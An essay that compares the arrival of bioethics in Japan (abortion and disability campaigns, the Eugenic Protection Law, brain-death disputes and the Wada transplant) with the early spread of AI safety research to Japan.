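# What the spread of bioethics into Japan suggests about internationalizing AI safety

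## What bioethics and AI safety are, and why Japan is a useful comparison

Bioethics is the study and public debate of moral questions raised by medicine and the life sciences, such as when a person counts as dead, how much a doctor must tell a patient, and who may experiment on whom. It took shape in the United States around 1970, and Japanese scholars, doctors and officials began to take it up in the late 1970s. They adopted some of it, fought over some of it and changed much of the rest. AI safety is a younger field concerned with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. It also developed mostly in the English-speaking world, and it began to reach Japan around 2018. Japan's experience with bioethics spans more than forty years and is well documented, while its experience with AI safety has barely begun. No published study seems to compare the two at length, so any lesson from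 one for the other is an inference.

### How bioethics formed in the United States

Until the 1960s, doctors decided questions of medical ethics themselves, and few people questioned whether they were the best judges of good conduct in their own field (Chadwick and Wilson, 2018, *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*). Then hospitals adopted kidney dialysis, mechanical ventilators and organ transplantation, which raised problems that medical training did not cover, such as whom to treat when there were too few machines. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher exposed 22 cases of unethical experiments on human subjects.

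Three years later the philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin opened an institute for such questions, later called The Hastings Center, on the second floor of Callahan's house in Hastings-on-Hudson, New York. The first money was a loan from Callahan's mother (Stevens 2014, *The History of Bioethics*). Within a year the founders had grants from John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, among others, and by 1977 their budget was $1 million. Callahan recalled in an anniversary essay for the center that its first major project was on brain death, a subject that later divided Japan. Brain death is the irreversible loss of all brain function while a ventilator keeps the heart beating.

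The Center opened before its field had a name. Van Rensselaer Potter, a cancer researcher at the University of Wisconsin, introduced the word "bioethics" in *Bioethics, the Science of Survival* (1970), but with a much wider meaning than it has now. Potter held that ethics "cannot be separated from a realistic understanding of ecology". The article calls for land, wildlife, population and consumption ethics, and makes the survival of the whole ecosystem the test of any system of values.

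At almost the same time, André Hellegers, a Dutch obstetrician at Georgetown University in Washington, began using the word more narrowly, for the ethical problems of medicine and biological research. He founded an institute there with money from the Kennedy family, in 1971 according to the Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *About the Institute* and in 1970 according to Chadwick and Wilson. Warren Reich (1995), in *The Word "Bioethics"*, found that the two camps clashed from the start and most people came to accept the Georgetown meaning, while Potter's stayed on the margins. Stevens connects this outcome to the kind of field the early bioethicists were building, since the narrow definition kept them at a distance from the environmental movement and favoured a profession over activism. It also suited committees, because a panel can decide whether to keep one patient on a ventilator much more easily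 than it can decide how much a society should consume.

Government gave the new experts work. Congress created a national commission on research with human subjects in 1974 and reserved most of its eleven seats for people who were neither scientists nor doctors. In 1978 the commission issued the Belmont Report, which bound researchers to three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. A year later Tom Beauchamp, the main author of that report, and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, in which they split beneficence in two and so arrived at four. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky experiments on pathogens, has a compact version of them:

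- Autonomy: respect and promote people's power to make their own choices.
- Non-maleficence: do not harm others.
- Beneficence: benefit others by protecting or promoting their well-being.
- Justice: share benefits and burdens fairly.

The principles can conflict. A doctor who hides a cancer diagnosis to spare the patient distress puts beneficence ahead of autonomy. Beauchamp and Childress advise balancing the two in such a case, but they give no fixed ranking to settle it.

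In *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, Shea (2020), a critic of Beauchamp and Childress's framework, judges that it is probably the most popular in bioethics today. Its reach abroad depends on their claim that the principles are grounded in a common morality, a set of norms that hold for "all persons in all places". Griffin Trotter, in an essay that Shea introduces, grants that a common morality exists but thinks it is small and thin. He argues that many of Beauchamp and Childress's norms come instead from modern liberal values that are popular among Western intellectuals. If Beauchamp and Childress are right, hospital staff outside the West who adopt the principles are writing down what they already believe, but if Trotter is right, they are taking on part of someone else's moral outlook.

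### AI safety and alignment

AI safety researchers try to prevent several kinds of harm. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank, summarizes a report that divides these harms into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, including a possible loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. It can fail even when no one means harm, because developers may describe a goal badly or a system may learn a different goal in training from the one they described. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has one chapter on assessing risk and another on making a trustworthy system, which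 covers defining its purpose, building it, and checking that it works as specified. Alignment belongs mostly to the second chapter.

The field of AI safety began in a few small institutions in the United States and Britain. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. University departments and AI companies joined during the 2010s.

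Most published work on AI safety still comes from a handful of countries. According to *AI safety*, a page of statistics from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), 21% of English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had an author at an American organization and 12% had one at a Chinese organization. Japan ranked tenth, with 931 articles, or 2%. When ETO counts only highly cited articles, Japan drops out of the top ten, while Singapore and South Korea enter it. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the analysts used a very broad definition of AI safety and a machine-learning model to select the articles. Their counts leave out anything without an English title and abstract, including work that Japanese researchers publish only in Japanese.

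Government involvement in AI safety has spread more widely than authorship. The countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of scientific reports. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), describes an advisory panel with members from 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

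### What it means to internationalize a field

A field can spread to another country through its concepts, its institutions or its norms. Its concepts spread when people there start using its terms to understand their own cases, as when a doctor in Osaka begins to speak of informed consent, meaning a patient's voluntary agreement after adequate explanation. Its institutions spread when, for example, a university sets up an ethics committee to review research. Its norms spread when people accept the underlying rules, such as that the patient decides rather than the family. Any of these can spread without the others. A hospital may have a consent form and a committee to check it, while its staff still ask the patient's eldest son to decide.

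People disagree about what "internationalization" means. In *Internationalization in Japanese Bioethics*, a talk at a UNESCO conference in Kobe in November 1997, the Japanese philosopher Masahiro Morioka observed that the Japanese had been discussing the internationalization of their society since the early 1980s without agreeing on what it was. In bioethics, he found two parties with opposite ideas of it. Those who wanted Japan to learn Western bioethics took it to mean following a basic world standard, such as fundamental human rights, and helping to write the world's rules. Those who wanted Japan to go its own way took it to mean speaking up for a local ethical tradition and so adding to the world's ethical ideas.

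Morioka, who personally sided with human rights, also warned against confusing internationalization with westernization, in which a society comes to resemble Western ones, or with modernization, the escape from a feudal order. Many Westerners dislike modernity, and Morioka cited the American pro-life movement as a reaction against a bioethics of rights. American practice could not serve as the world standard either, since the United States was then refusing a proposed international limit on carbon dioxide, and European countries could not agree among themselves about reproductive medicine. Morioka thought that insisting on strictly universal standards would leave very few concepts, such as human dignity, love and compassion. This is a real difficulty for the first party, because the more countries a standard has to satisfy, the less guidance it gives doctors.

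### Muehlhauser's study of how fields grow

Bioethics has already been studied with AI safety in mind. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2017) examines how new fields established themselves in the past. Muehlhauser wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that had begun funding research on risks from advanced AI. Muehlhauser chose cases partly for their resemblance to AI-risk research, which the study described as "nascent" in mid-2016, and partly for the quality of the available histories. Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories, took notes, and wrote up the resulting impressions. Bioethics received the most thorough treatment, though Muehlhauser warns that even this account may be substantially wrong.

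Muehlhauser's main finding is that authority over medical ethics passed from doctors to bioethicists largely because doctors had neglected the subject. He cites the historian Robert Baker, who notes that from 1903 through the 1970s the American Medical Association left each physician to interpret professional standards by private conscience. When judges, officials and medical schools wanted guidance, they turned to bioethicists. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 the share that did was 84%. Baker argues that European medical societies had stayed involved in medical ethics, and that bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities. The Dutch doctors' association, for example, worked out the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists a part in any major decision.

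Funding helped bioethics grow. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s on what he calls the obvious things, including research centres, workshops and visiting scholarships, and says they also "got lucky". The Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Without the early donors, the field would probably have grown much more slowly, though Muehlhauser concedes this is hard to know.

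Muehlhauser leaves open whether the revolution did good. Stevens is more critical, and argues that bioethicists turned a political criticism of science, widely read in the 1950s and 1960s, into ethical questions that officials could manage with guidelines. In Stevens's view, this eased the public into accepting technologies it had found alarming. Funders played some part. In 1971 a contact at the federal health department told the Hastings Center that administrators would take little interest unless it solved problems as well as analysing them. The Center's fellows understood that meeting this demand would leave the deeper problems unexamined.

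The study contains almost nothing about the spread of bioethics abroad. It includes Baker's comparison with Europe and a passing remark that Americans' creation "was then exported worldwide", and its bibliography mentions a book with chapters on France and Pakistan. The main text never refers to Japan. A funder interested in AI risk therefore examined how American bioethics grew at home but not what became of it elsewhere.

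### Why Japan, and a timeline

No country that imported bioethics is typical. Chadwick and Wilson caution against generalizing from the American history. In their examples, the *British Medical Journal* dismissed bioethics as "an American trend" in the 1970s, while Singapore's government promoted it in the 1990s to reassure foreign investors in biomedicine. Japan is a useful case for two reasons. First, it was a rich democracy with advanced hospitals, so neither poverty nor a lack of equipment explains why its parliament took until 1997 to let surgeons remove organs from brain-dead donors. Second, the arguments were public. *A Brief History of Bioethics in Japan* (Akabayashi, 2020) describes a nationwide debate on brain death among doctors, religious groups, politicians, journalists and the general population. However, much of the evidence comes from people who took part, including Akabayashi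 and Morioka, and they do not always agree.

Akabayashi, a professor of biomedical ethics at the University of Tokyo, divides the history of bioethics in Japan into three phases. The first, Introduction (1980–1999), was a time of translating American texts and debating the end of life. In the second, Development (2000–2010), debate moved to the beginning of life and the status of the embryo, ministries issued research guidelines, and Kyoto University (2000) and the University of Tokyo (2003) opened graduate departments of biomedical ethics. In the third, the Recent Past (2011 onward), Japan took up what Akabayashi calls its own issues, such as regenerative medicine, although Akabayashi adds that none is unique to Japan.

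| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | Callahan and Gaylin open the Hastings Center |
| 1970 | Potter publishes the word "bioethics" |
| 1971 | Hellegers founds the Kennedy Institute |
| 1979 | Beauchamp and Childress publish the four principles |
| 1980–1999 | Akabayashi's first phase; Japan passes the Organ Transplant Law in 1997 |
| 2000–2010 | Akabayashi's second phase; the first AI-risk institutes open in the United States (2000) and Britain (2005) |
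| 2011 onward | Akabayashi's third phase |
| 2018 | Work on AI alignment begins to reach Japan |
| February 2024 | The Japanese government sets up the Japan AI Safety Institute |

Morioka would start the Japanese part of this table a decade earlier, with the women's liberation movement that formed in Japan in 1970. The movement went on to fight a government-led campaign against abortion, and Morioka counts its arguments about the state, the body and reproduction as the first Japanese bioethics. Its members knew little of the women's movements abroad. On this dating, Japan already had its own bioethics when American bioethics arrived.

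## How bioethics reached Japan, 1970 to 1988

### The campaign over the Eugenic Protection Law

Japan's women's liberation movement fought its main campaign over the Eugenic Protection Law of 1948. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the law unanimously at a time of overpopulation and rising illegal abortion, according to the health ministry's chronology, *旧優生保護法に係るこれまでの経緯*. The law allowed doctors to perform abortions, which the Criminal Code of 1907 otherwise treats as a crime, as the lawyer Rihito Kimura notes in *Dynamics and Change of Bioethics in Japan* (2004). It also allowed them to sterilize people with certain illnesses and disabilities in order to "prevent the birth of inferior descendants".

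The Supreme Court of Japan's *2023 (Ju) 1319* (2024), which condemned the sterilization provisions, describes how they worked. Some operations required the consent of the patient and the patient's spouse. For others, a doctor applied to a prefectural board, and if the board agreed, a surgeon could operate over the patient's objection. In 1953 a vice-minister told prefectural governors that restraint, anaesthetics or deception might be acceptable where truly unavoidable. In 1954 and 1957 ministry officials wrote to the prefectures to complain that they were performing fewer operations than planned.

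By the late 1960s the government was more worried about the abortion provisions. Morioka (2015), in *Feminism, Disability, and Brain Death*, explains that officials feared a shrinking population, and that more than 99% of abortions took place under a clause that permitted them for economic reasons. In 1972 the government put a bill before the Diet that would have abolished that clause and added severe fetal disability as a ground for abortion. The bill alarmed one group because it restricted abortion for women in general, and another because it allowed abortion on the ground of disability.

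While feminists in Europe and North America were fighting to legalize abortion, Japanese feminists were fighting to keep it legal. They wanted the state to stay out of women's sex lives and childbearing, and each woman to decide whether to give birth. They also called for a society in which women could have children in peace and would want to have them. Chupiren, which Misako Enoki founded in 1972, took the most radical position. Its members called abortion a fundamental right, described the fetus as in a sense part of the woman's body, and compared a woman who has an abortion to a lizard that sheds its tail to save itself.

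Mitsu Tanaka, the movement's most charismatic leader, disliked this talk of rights. In a 1972 article she asked whether a fetus, if it is a human being, does not also have a right to live. She wrote that if she chose an abortion she would regard herself as "nothing but a killer", and would then do all she could to denounce the society that had driven her to it. Tanaka did not want the state to restrict abortion. She thought a woman could feel both that she must be free to choose and that abortion kills. She called moving back and forth between these feelings *torimidashi*, which Morioka renders as "the swaying of the confused self", and she did not try to resolve it. Many women's groups shared her discomfort and campaigned for the freedom to choose while avoiding the phrase "right to abortion".

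Disabled people objected to the other half of the bill. The Blue Grass Group (Aoi Shiba no Kai) began as a friendship society for people with cerebral palsy and turned to protest after Koichi Yokotsuka and Hiroshi Yokota joined in the late 1960s. In 1970 a mother in Kanagawa prefecture killed her child, who had cerebral palsy, and the public sympathized with her. Yokotsuka and Yokota concluded that most people thought a disabled life was bound to be unhappy, an attitude they called "the egoism of the healthy people". In that year's declaration, Yokota wrote that modern society saw the group's members as "an existence which should not exist". He rejected love and justice because he found the same egoism in them, and he refused to propose solutions because he thought easy ones led to dangerous compromises.

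The group had several objections to the fetal clause. By passing it, the Diet would in effect declare disabled people unwelcome. The clause would also wear down living disabled people, because they would keep meeting others who wondered why they had been born at all in an age of prenatal tests. And the reasoning behind it could extend to anyone who did not produce goods, including old people and accident victims. Unlike most arguments against abortion, the objection about living disabled people does not depend on whether a fetus is a person.

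### The conflict over selective abortion

At first the two movements fought the bill together. Then the Blue Grass activists concluded that the freedom to choose abortion, which the women's groups demanded, included the freedom to abort a fetus because it was disabled. They could not accept this, so they rejected that freedom altogether and accused the women's groups of the same egoism they saw in the general public.

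Some of the women accepted the charge. In a 1973 leaflet, members of the Kawasaki Women's Conference admitted that they had wished for "healthy and normal babies", and wrote that they had to start by confronting "our own inner eugenic ideology". In the 1980s activists began to call this "inner eugenic thought", and it became a central term in Japanese bioethics. It refers to the ordinary private wish for a healthy child, whereas eugenics usually means a policy, such as the sterilization of patients, which citizens can oppose and legislators can repeal. Yokota found inner eugenic thought among disabled people too. He wrote about a pregnant woman with cerebral palsy who hoped that her baby would be healthy, and argued that she was denying her own existence by hoping for this.

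This standard is severe. A parent can surely hope for a healthy child, much as she might hope for a clever one, without thinking that sick people should not exist. Yokota could answer that the two are harder to keep apart in practice, because people act on the hope once doctors offer them a test. The concept has lasted partly because prenatal testing has made his argument more pressing.

In 1973 Tanaka's organization, the Ribu Shinjuku Center, proposed reuniting the two movements by calling for a society in which women could hope to give birth whether or not the baby was disabled. Its members wrote that the right to abortion did not contradict the liberation of disabled people. This shifted the argument from what a woman may choose to the conditions in which she chooses. It did not refute the Blue Grass Group's reasoning, since some women in that society might still decide against a disabled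 child, but it gave both movements something to campaign for. Morioka considers the proposal the basis of the grass-roots bioethics of the late 1970s and 1980s.

Neither of the bill's two changes became law. Kimura attributes the absence of a fetal clause to vigorous opposition from advocates for disabled people. The language of rights spread later, once campaigners saw that they could use it against their own government. In 1982 the women's group SOSHIREN declared the choice whether to give birth a fundamental human right, and linked its campaign to feminism around the world.

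### Disagreement about when Japanese bioethics began

In *An Outline of the History of Bioethics in Japan*, Morioka considers 1972 the crucial year, though none of the campaigners used the word "bioethics". Akabayashi instead starts his history with the translations of the 1980s. As a medical student in the 1970s, he was interested in euthanasia, abortion and whether doctors should disclose a cancer diagnosis, but found no academic field in Japan equipped for such questions. An American student at an exchange conference told him that this interest had a name.

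The two accounts are consistent on the facts but differ on whether a field begins when people argue about its questions or when scholars have a name, a literature and university posts for it. The philosopher Tsuchiya (1998) noted that debates in the early 1970s on heart transplants, abortion and prenatal diagnosis drew broad public attention, but people did not class them as bioethics because hardly anyone in Japan had heard of the field.

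Other participants give different dates. *A Short History of Bioethics in Japan* (Takahashi 2005) begins with research in medical law, which Japanese scholars took up as early as Americans took up bioethics. Kimura begins with a movement among the lay public in the late 1970s. The choice of date often reflects the author's own role in the history. Akabayashi holds a chair in the academic field, Kimura led part of the lay movement, and Morioka's first book on the subject, published in 1988, was subtitled "Beyond Bioethics".

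The choice of starting date also affects what a historian notices. Akabayashi calls it a mystery that abortion never stirred as much debate in Japan as the status of the embryo did after 2000. This is less puzzling if the history starts in 1972, because women and disabled people had by then argued about abortion at length outside the universities. However, Morioka's evidence comes largely from leaflets and activists' journals, which are good evidence of what the leaders thought but weak evidence of how many people agreed with them.

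### What became of the law

The campaigners of 1972 stopped the bill, but the sterilization provisions remained in the law. The Blue Grass Group's leaflet against the bill had objected to the phrase about inferior descendants. The Diet removed that phrase in 1996, when it deleted the eugenic provisions and renamed the statute the Maternal Health Act. By then academics had been running a national bioethics association for about eight years.

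The Supreme Court of Japan, using health ministry records, put the number of people sterilized under these provisions at about 25,000. The figure includes operations with consent, but consent sometimes meant little. One of the plaintiffs was a deaf man whose wife, also deaf, became pregnant in 1960. Her mother took her to a hospital, where doctors ended the pregnancy and sterilized her, counting the mother's consent as the couple's own. Kimura reports more than 400,000 involuntary operations between 1955 and 1967 alone, which is hard to reconcile with the official records and may include operations that women requested for other reasons. In addition, about 59,000 people had to end pregnancies they wanted to continue, according to the Children and Families Agency (こども家庭庁) apology leaflet, *旧優生保護法について 国からの謝罪とお願い*.

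The government long refused to pay compensation. In 1998 the United Nations Human Rights Committee recommended a right to it, and in 2006 the government replied that the operations had been legal. Victims began to sue in 2018, and the following year the Diet offered each of them 3.2 million yen. On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the provisions had violated the constitution from the start and that legislators had acted illegally in passing them. The state had argued that the claims came too late under the Civil Code, but the court did not let it rely on the time limit, because it had promoted the operations for some 48 years and then kept insisting they were lawful.

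Two weeks later the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, apologized to the plaintiffs in person. In October 2024 the Diet passed a law that gives 15 million yen to each person sterilized, 5 million to a spouse and 2 million to a person forced to have an abortion. People can file claims for five years from January 2025. By the end of September 2026 officials had received 2,847 claims and approved 2,061, but only 933 of the approvals were for the 15 million yen due to a sterilized person (*旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定 本人の補償金は8件 9月末の累計認定は2061件*, a Japanese news report by 春夏冬, 2026). Hospitals and prefectures often have no record of an operation, so the review panel accepts a claimant's testimony if it is plausible and not clearly unreasonable.

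### Potter in translation, and a Japanese name

The word "bioethics" reached Japan while the abortion campaigns were still recent, but its arrival was unrelated to them. In 1974 a Tokyo publisher, Diamond Sha, published a Japanese edition of Potter's book *Bioethics: Bridge to the Future*, with the subtitle "the science of survival". It rendered the English word as *baioeshikkusu*, a phonetic borrowing of the kind written in katakana, the Japanese script for foreign words. Few people noticed the book. According to Tsuchiya, bioethics was still taking shape even in the United States, and Japanese scholars and journalists did not think it yet had the literature of a proper field.

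The books they were waiting for came from the Kennedy Institute at Georgetown, above all the *Encyclopedia of Bioethics* of 1978. Morioka describes Japan as importing the word "bioethics" twice, first in the 1970s as Potter's science of survival and then in the late 1980s as an academic discipline concerned with advanced medicine. The ecological meaning was available in Japanese first, but it had few readers to defend it when the medical literature arrived.

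The word "bioethics" was first translated into Japanese in 1977 as *seimei rinri*, from *seimei* (life) and *rinri* (an ethic), and the translation came into public use in 1978. Scholars who want to make clear that they mean a field of study add *gaku* and write *seimei rinrigaku*. Japanese philosophers had long been discussing *seimei*, and 服部 (2023), in *近代日本における「生命」概念の変遷とその「生命倫理」への影響*, argues that those discussions have influenced what "life" means in *seimei rinri* today.

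The choice between the two names became a dispute about the field itself. Kimura objected that the translated name makes people overlook the roots of bioethics in human rights and grass-roots movements. 足立 (2011) agrees in *臨床倫理委員会に関する一考察*, a paper on hospital ethics committees, and uses the katakana form for that reason. 玉井 gives some support for the complaint in *生命倫理学への招待*, an introduction for medical readers, remarking that many people in Japan take *seimei rinrigaku* to mean just medical ethics. But the translation may not be the cause, since the meaning of "bioethics" at Georgetown was nearly as narrow.

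### Takemi and Kimura

According to Tsuchiya, two people with very different aims for bioethics did the most to introduce it to the Japanese public between 1979 and 1984.

Taro Takemi, president of the Japan Medical Association from 1957 to 1982, wrote an article on the traditional ethics of Japanese doctors for the 1978 encyclopedia. He had long promoted his own study of human survival, which he came to call "survival science", and Tsuchiya thinks he felt some sympathy with Potter. In 1980 Takemi presented bioethics as a new system that would unite the ethics of ordinary people and of doctors. He wrote that the old ethics was negative and only dictated what people ought not to do, while the new one would be positive, cope with the development of modern science, and be prior to rights and duties.

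The phrase "prior to rights and duties" mattered in practice because, if ethics comes before rights, a patient who disagrees with a doctor has no right to invoke, and much depends on who gets to explain the ethics. The association's record on this is not encouraging. Its 1951 statement on the ethics of physicians was built around *jin*, the Confucian virtue of benevolence, and described doctors as an elite who should always think of the patient's welfare. In 1968 Takemi organized consultations to update the statement, but they produced a book and no new code. He also ran an interdisciplinary project on the life sciences that covered the allocation of medical resources and high-technology medicine, but by Kimura's account its professional orientation effectively excluded the lay public. Kimura was a rival, so his judgement is not neutral, though the failure to produce a new code supports it.

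Kimura had begun as a specialist in Asian family law. While teaching at the University of Saigon during the Vietnam War, he met people who had suffered genetic harm from herbicides. The experience turned him towards genetics, the life sciences and human rights, and in 1980 he came to the Kennedy Institute. In the early 1980s he and the photojournalist Akihiko Okamura toured Japan giving lectures. They wanted to protect patients and research subjects in Japan, so they stressed the influence of the human rights movements of the 1960s on American bioethics. Kimura later defined bioethics as "a human rights movement and public policy making" that concerned all aspects of life as well as medicine.

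Some Japanese citizens were already interested in bioethics. People in Tokyo, Kyoto and Nagoya had formed study groups during the 1970s, and members of these groups went on to volunteer in medical services. Protesters issued a short declaration of patients' rights in 1970, after a surgeon in Sapporo performed Japan's first heart transplant. In 1984 a group of patients, lawyers, physicians and journalists issued a more systematic declaration, which had no official authority.

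Tsuchiya judged that neither Takemi nor Kimura described American bioethics accurately, and that each had in effect made up his own. Kimura's version was closer to the source but still selective, since the American founders had relied on foundations and federal commissions more than on protest. Few Japanese could have noticed the differences in the early 1980s, when there were few other sources of information, and most people took the two men's versions for the original.

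### How the word became common in 1985

All this lecturing and writing did not bring the word into the news. In the early 1980s journalists who covered biomedical questions still preferred *raifu saiensu*, a borrowing of "life science". In Tsuchiya's account, officials and politicians changed that. In 1984 the Ministry of Health and Welfare set up a Special Advisory Board on Life and Ethics, whose Japanese title contained both *seimei* and *rinri*. The board published its report in 1985 and then stopped work. The same year members of the Diet founded a league for bioethics and put *seimei rinri* in its name. Journalists now had official bodies to report on, and they began to use the word for biomedical issues in general.

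The word therefore became common through a ministry and a parliament, and in its translated form, which Kimura thought the worse of the two. It is hard to tell how much the two bodies achieved by themselves, because the public quarrel over brain death was growing at the same time. The league's book on politics and bioethics dealt with brain death and transplants, and Matsui, in *The Acceptance and Development of Bioethics in Japan*, also connects the popularity of bioethics in the late 1980s with that quarrel. Journalists might well have needed a name for the subject soon anyway.

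Obayashi (1987) observed in *Basis of Bioethics* that bioethics had gradually become an important subject in Japan over the previous ten years, but that the discussions there were quite different from those in the United States. Obayashi looked for the reason in the two countries' social environments.

### The philosophers and the two societies

In the late 1980s university scholars took up bioethics. Historians analysed how biomedical ethics had arisen in the United States, and philosophers translated and summarized the English-language literature. The translations drew more students into the field than the histories did. Tsuchiya was one of many students who began with them and went on to do research in bioethics, so this generation learned the field from American texts. Universities also began to teach it. In 1987 Waseda University made bioethics a compulsory course in its new School of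 Human Sciences, where specialists in medicine, biology and law taught it together.

The new researchers and some journalists founded two national societies, the Japanese Association for Bioethics and the Bioethics Research Society. Kimura dates the association's founding to 1987, and Morioka dates it to 1988. By the early 2000s the association had more than eight hundred members and published a journal.

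The scholars who built these institutions paid little attention to the campaigners of the 1970s. Morioka records that some citizens' groups criticized academic bioethics from its beginning, arguing that it only served to justify the desires of scientists and people in power. Historians have made much the same complaint about the American field, but they were looking back on something their own country had produced. The Japanese groups were objecting while scholars imported a field and passed over arguments the groups had been making for fifteen years.

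### Tsuchiya's three meanings

By the end of the 1980s, people in Japan were using the same pair of words for different things. Tsuchiya offered a rough division into three meanings.

| What bioethics is | Name in Japanese | Who understood it this way |
|---|---|---|
| A new system of ethics | *Seimei rinri* or *baioeshikkusu* | People whom Takemi had influenced |
| A human rights movement | *Baioeshikkusu* | Advocates of patients' rights, following Kimura |
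| An interdisciplinary field of research on medicine and the life sciences | *Seimei rinrigaku* or *baioeshikkusu* | Academic researchers |

Tsuchiya did not explain why each group chose as it did, but the groups' circumstances suggest some reasons. Takemi led a profession that was used to deciding ethical questions for itself and now faced technologies its old rules did not cover. A new system of ethics let doctors admit that the rules were out of date without giving up their authority to write new ones.

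Patient advocates had no statute to rely on and faced doctors who routinely withheld cancer diagnoses. American bioethics gave them a recent example of lay people and courts obliging doctors to explain themselves. The foreign name also suited them, because the medical association already used the Japanese word *rinri* (ethics) for its own code of conduct.

The third meaning in the table, a field of research, was the useful one for academics. A field can have a journal, a society, courses and eventually professorships, and scholars can work in it without siding with either doctors or patients. Tsuchiya was one of these academics but was dissatisfied with what they had built. He told the congress in 1998 that Japanese bioethics still had no method or principles of its own, and he wanted it to start by examining Japanese medical crimes during the war.

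None of the three meanings came from the campaigns of 1972. Kimura's came closest, since he saw women's liberation as one of the movements behind American bioethics, but he took his example from the United States rather than from Tanaka or Yokota. Morioka wrote in 2015 that activists had by then begun communicating with the academic societies, but that a gulf remained between them.

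## Brain death, from the 1968 heart transplant to the 1997 law

### Wada's transplant in Sapporo

The dispute over brain death, which made bioethics a familiar word in Japan in the late 1980s, goes back to an operation on 8 August 1968. That day Juro Wada, a surgeon at Sapporo Medical College, transplanted the heart of a 21-year-old student, the victim of a drowning accident, into an 18-year-old man with heart valve disease. It was Japan's first heart transplant and the world's thirtieth. Newspapers praised it but turned critical after the recipient died 83 days later.

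Critics suspected that the recipient had not needed a new heart and that the donor could have lived. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations investigated and published its findings in 1971. *和田心臓移植事件50年*, by the historian of medicine 村岡 (2019), compares those findings with the report that Wada's team published in a medical journal.

Wada's team wrote that the recipient had such severe disease in several valves that only a transplant could help him. The college's professor of internal medicine, who had sent him to the surgeons for an ordinary valve replacement, disagreed. He had found disease in the mitral valve alone, and thought the young man could have lived at least three years without surgery, or done light work for about ten with an artificial valve. The surgeons kept the removed heart for half a year before giving it to the pathologists. The bar federation's committee concluded that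 by then someone had replaced the heart's aortic valve with another person's.

The allegations about the donor were worse. He had revived in the ambulance, and the first doctor to examine him found him unconscious but stable. The director of that hospital then sent him 40 kilometres to Wada's college for high-pressure oxygen, saying that he had begun to writhe in distress, which his mother denied. Wada's surgeons took him to their own department and kept the anaesthetists and nurses away. They gave him an anaesthetic and a muscle relaxant, which are not appropriate for reviving an unconscious patient, and ten times the usual dose of a steroid, which the committee could explain only as a precaution against rejection of the heart. They connected him to a heart-lung machine and let his parents see him on it before asking for their consent. His mother later recalled being grateful that the doctors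 had done so much. Wada's team put the time of death at 2:05 in the morning, but an electrocardiogram still showed a heart rhythm at 2:29.

The committee held that Wada should answer for the deaths of both patients. It was a committee of human rights lawyers, not a court, and 村岡 shares its hostility to Wada. But much of its evidence came from doctors who had treated the two patients, and Wada's side never publicly answered it in detail.

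Wada was never tried, but histories in English often get the legal outcome wrong. Brannigan (1992), in *A chronicle of organ transplant progress in Japan*, writes that he faced a murder charge and was eventually acquitted, and Weyrauch, in *Acceptance of Whole-Brain Death Criteria for Determination of Death*, adds that he was arrested. In December 1968 six practitioners of Chinese herbal medicine filed a complaint accusing Wada of murder and of manslaughter through professional negligence. On 2 September 1970 the Sapporo prosecutors announced, after consulting the supreme prosecutor's office in Tokyo, that they would not indict him because the evidence was insufficient. *Transplant in Japan* (1970), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, recorded the decision the next day, and Wada's obituary in The Japan Times (2011) agrees. Wada took the decision as proof that the operation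 had been legal, though it showed only that the prosecutors did not think they could prove a crime.

### The long halt and the Tsukuba complaint

Heart surgeons then stopped discussing transplants even among themselves. In *Public Sphere for Brain Death and Transplantation in Japan*, Kokubo reports finding no mention of heart transplantation in one of their main journals between 1970 and 1983. Fear was one reason, and another was that most recipients died soon after the operation, which led surgeons everywhere to do fewer heart transplants in the 1970s. But Kokubo considers the silence in Japan unnatural, since there were still patients whom no other treatment could save.

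Neurologists kept working on how to diagnose brain death. In 1974 a committee of the Japanese EEG Society, whose members study the brain's electrical activity, reviewed about 200 cases and published Japan's first criteria. The criteria applied only to patients whose illness or injury had begun in the brain itself. Meanwhile, surgeons transplanted kidneys and corneas, which they could take after the donor's heart had stopped. A 1979 law allowed such removal with the family's consent.

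In the early 1980s cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses rejection, made heart transplants much more successful abroad. In 1983 a newspaper quoted Akemi Nakata, who needed a new heart and lungs, as saying it was sad that people with no connection to patients were arguing heatedly about brain death while she could do nothing about her own life. Nakata became the first Japanese patient on the waiting list at Stanford, and died in 1988 without a transplant. Other patients went abroad from 1984 on, often with money from public appeals, and their journeys kept the subject in the news.

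In December 1984 surgeons at Tsukuba University took a pancreas and kidneys from a 43-year-old woman while her heart was still beating. They gave the pancreas and one kidney to a 29-year-old man or woman with diabetes (the published account does not record which) and the other kidney to another patient. The woman had been under psychiatric care, and her husband consented, saying that she had wanted to donate. The Patients' Rights Conference, a group of 17 people based at Tokyo University Hospital, asked prosecutors to charge the surgeons with murder. Its representative, Katsunori Honda, gave these reasons:

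- Doctors might have abandoned treatment that the donor needed.
- They had taken organs from a brain-dead patient before Japan had settled how to diagnose brain death.
- The donor's mental illness made her competence doubtful, and so her guardian's consent as well.
- The recipient might have lived longer on insulin and dialysis.

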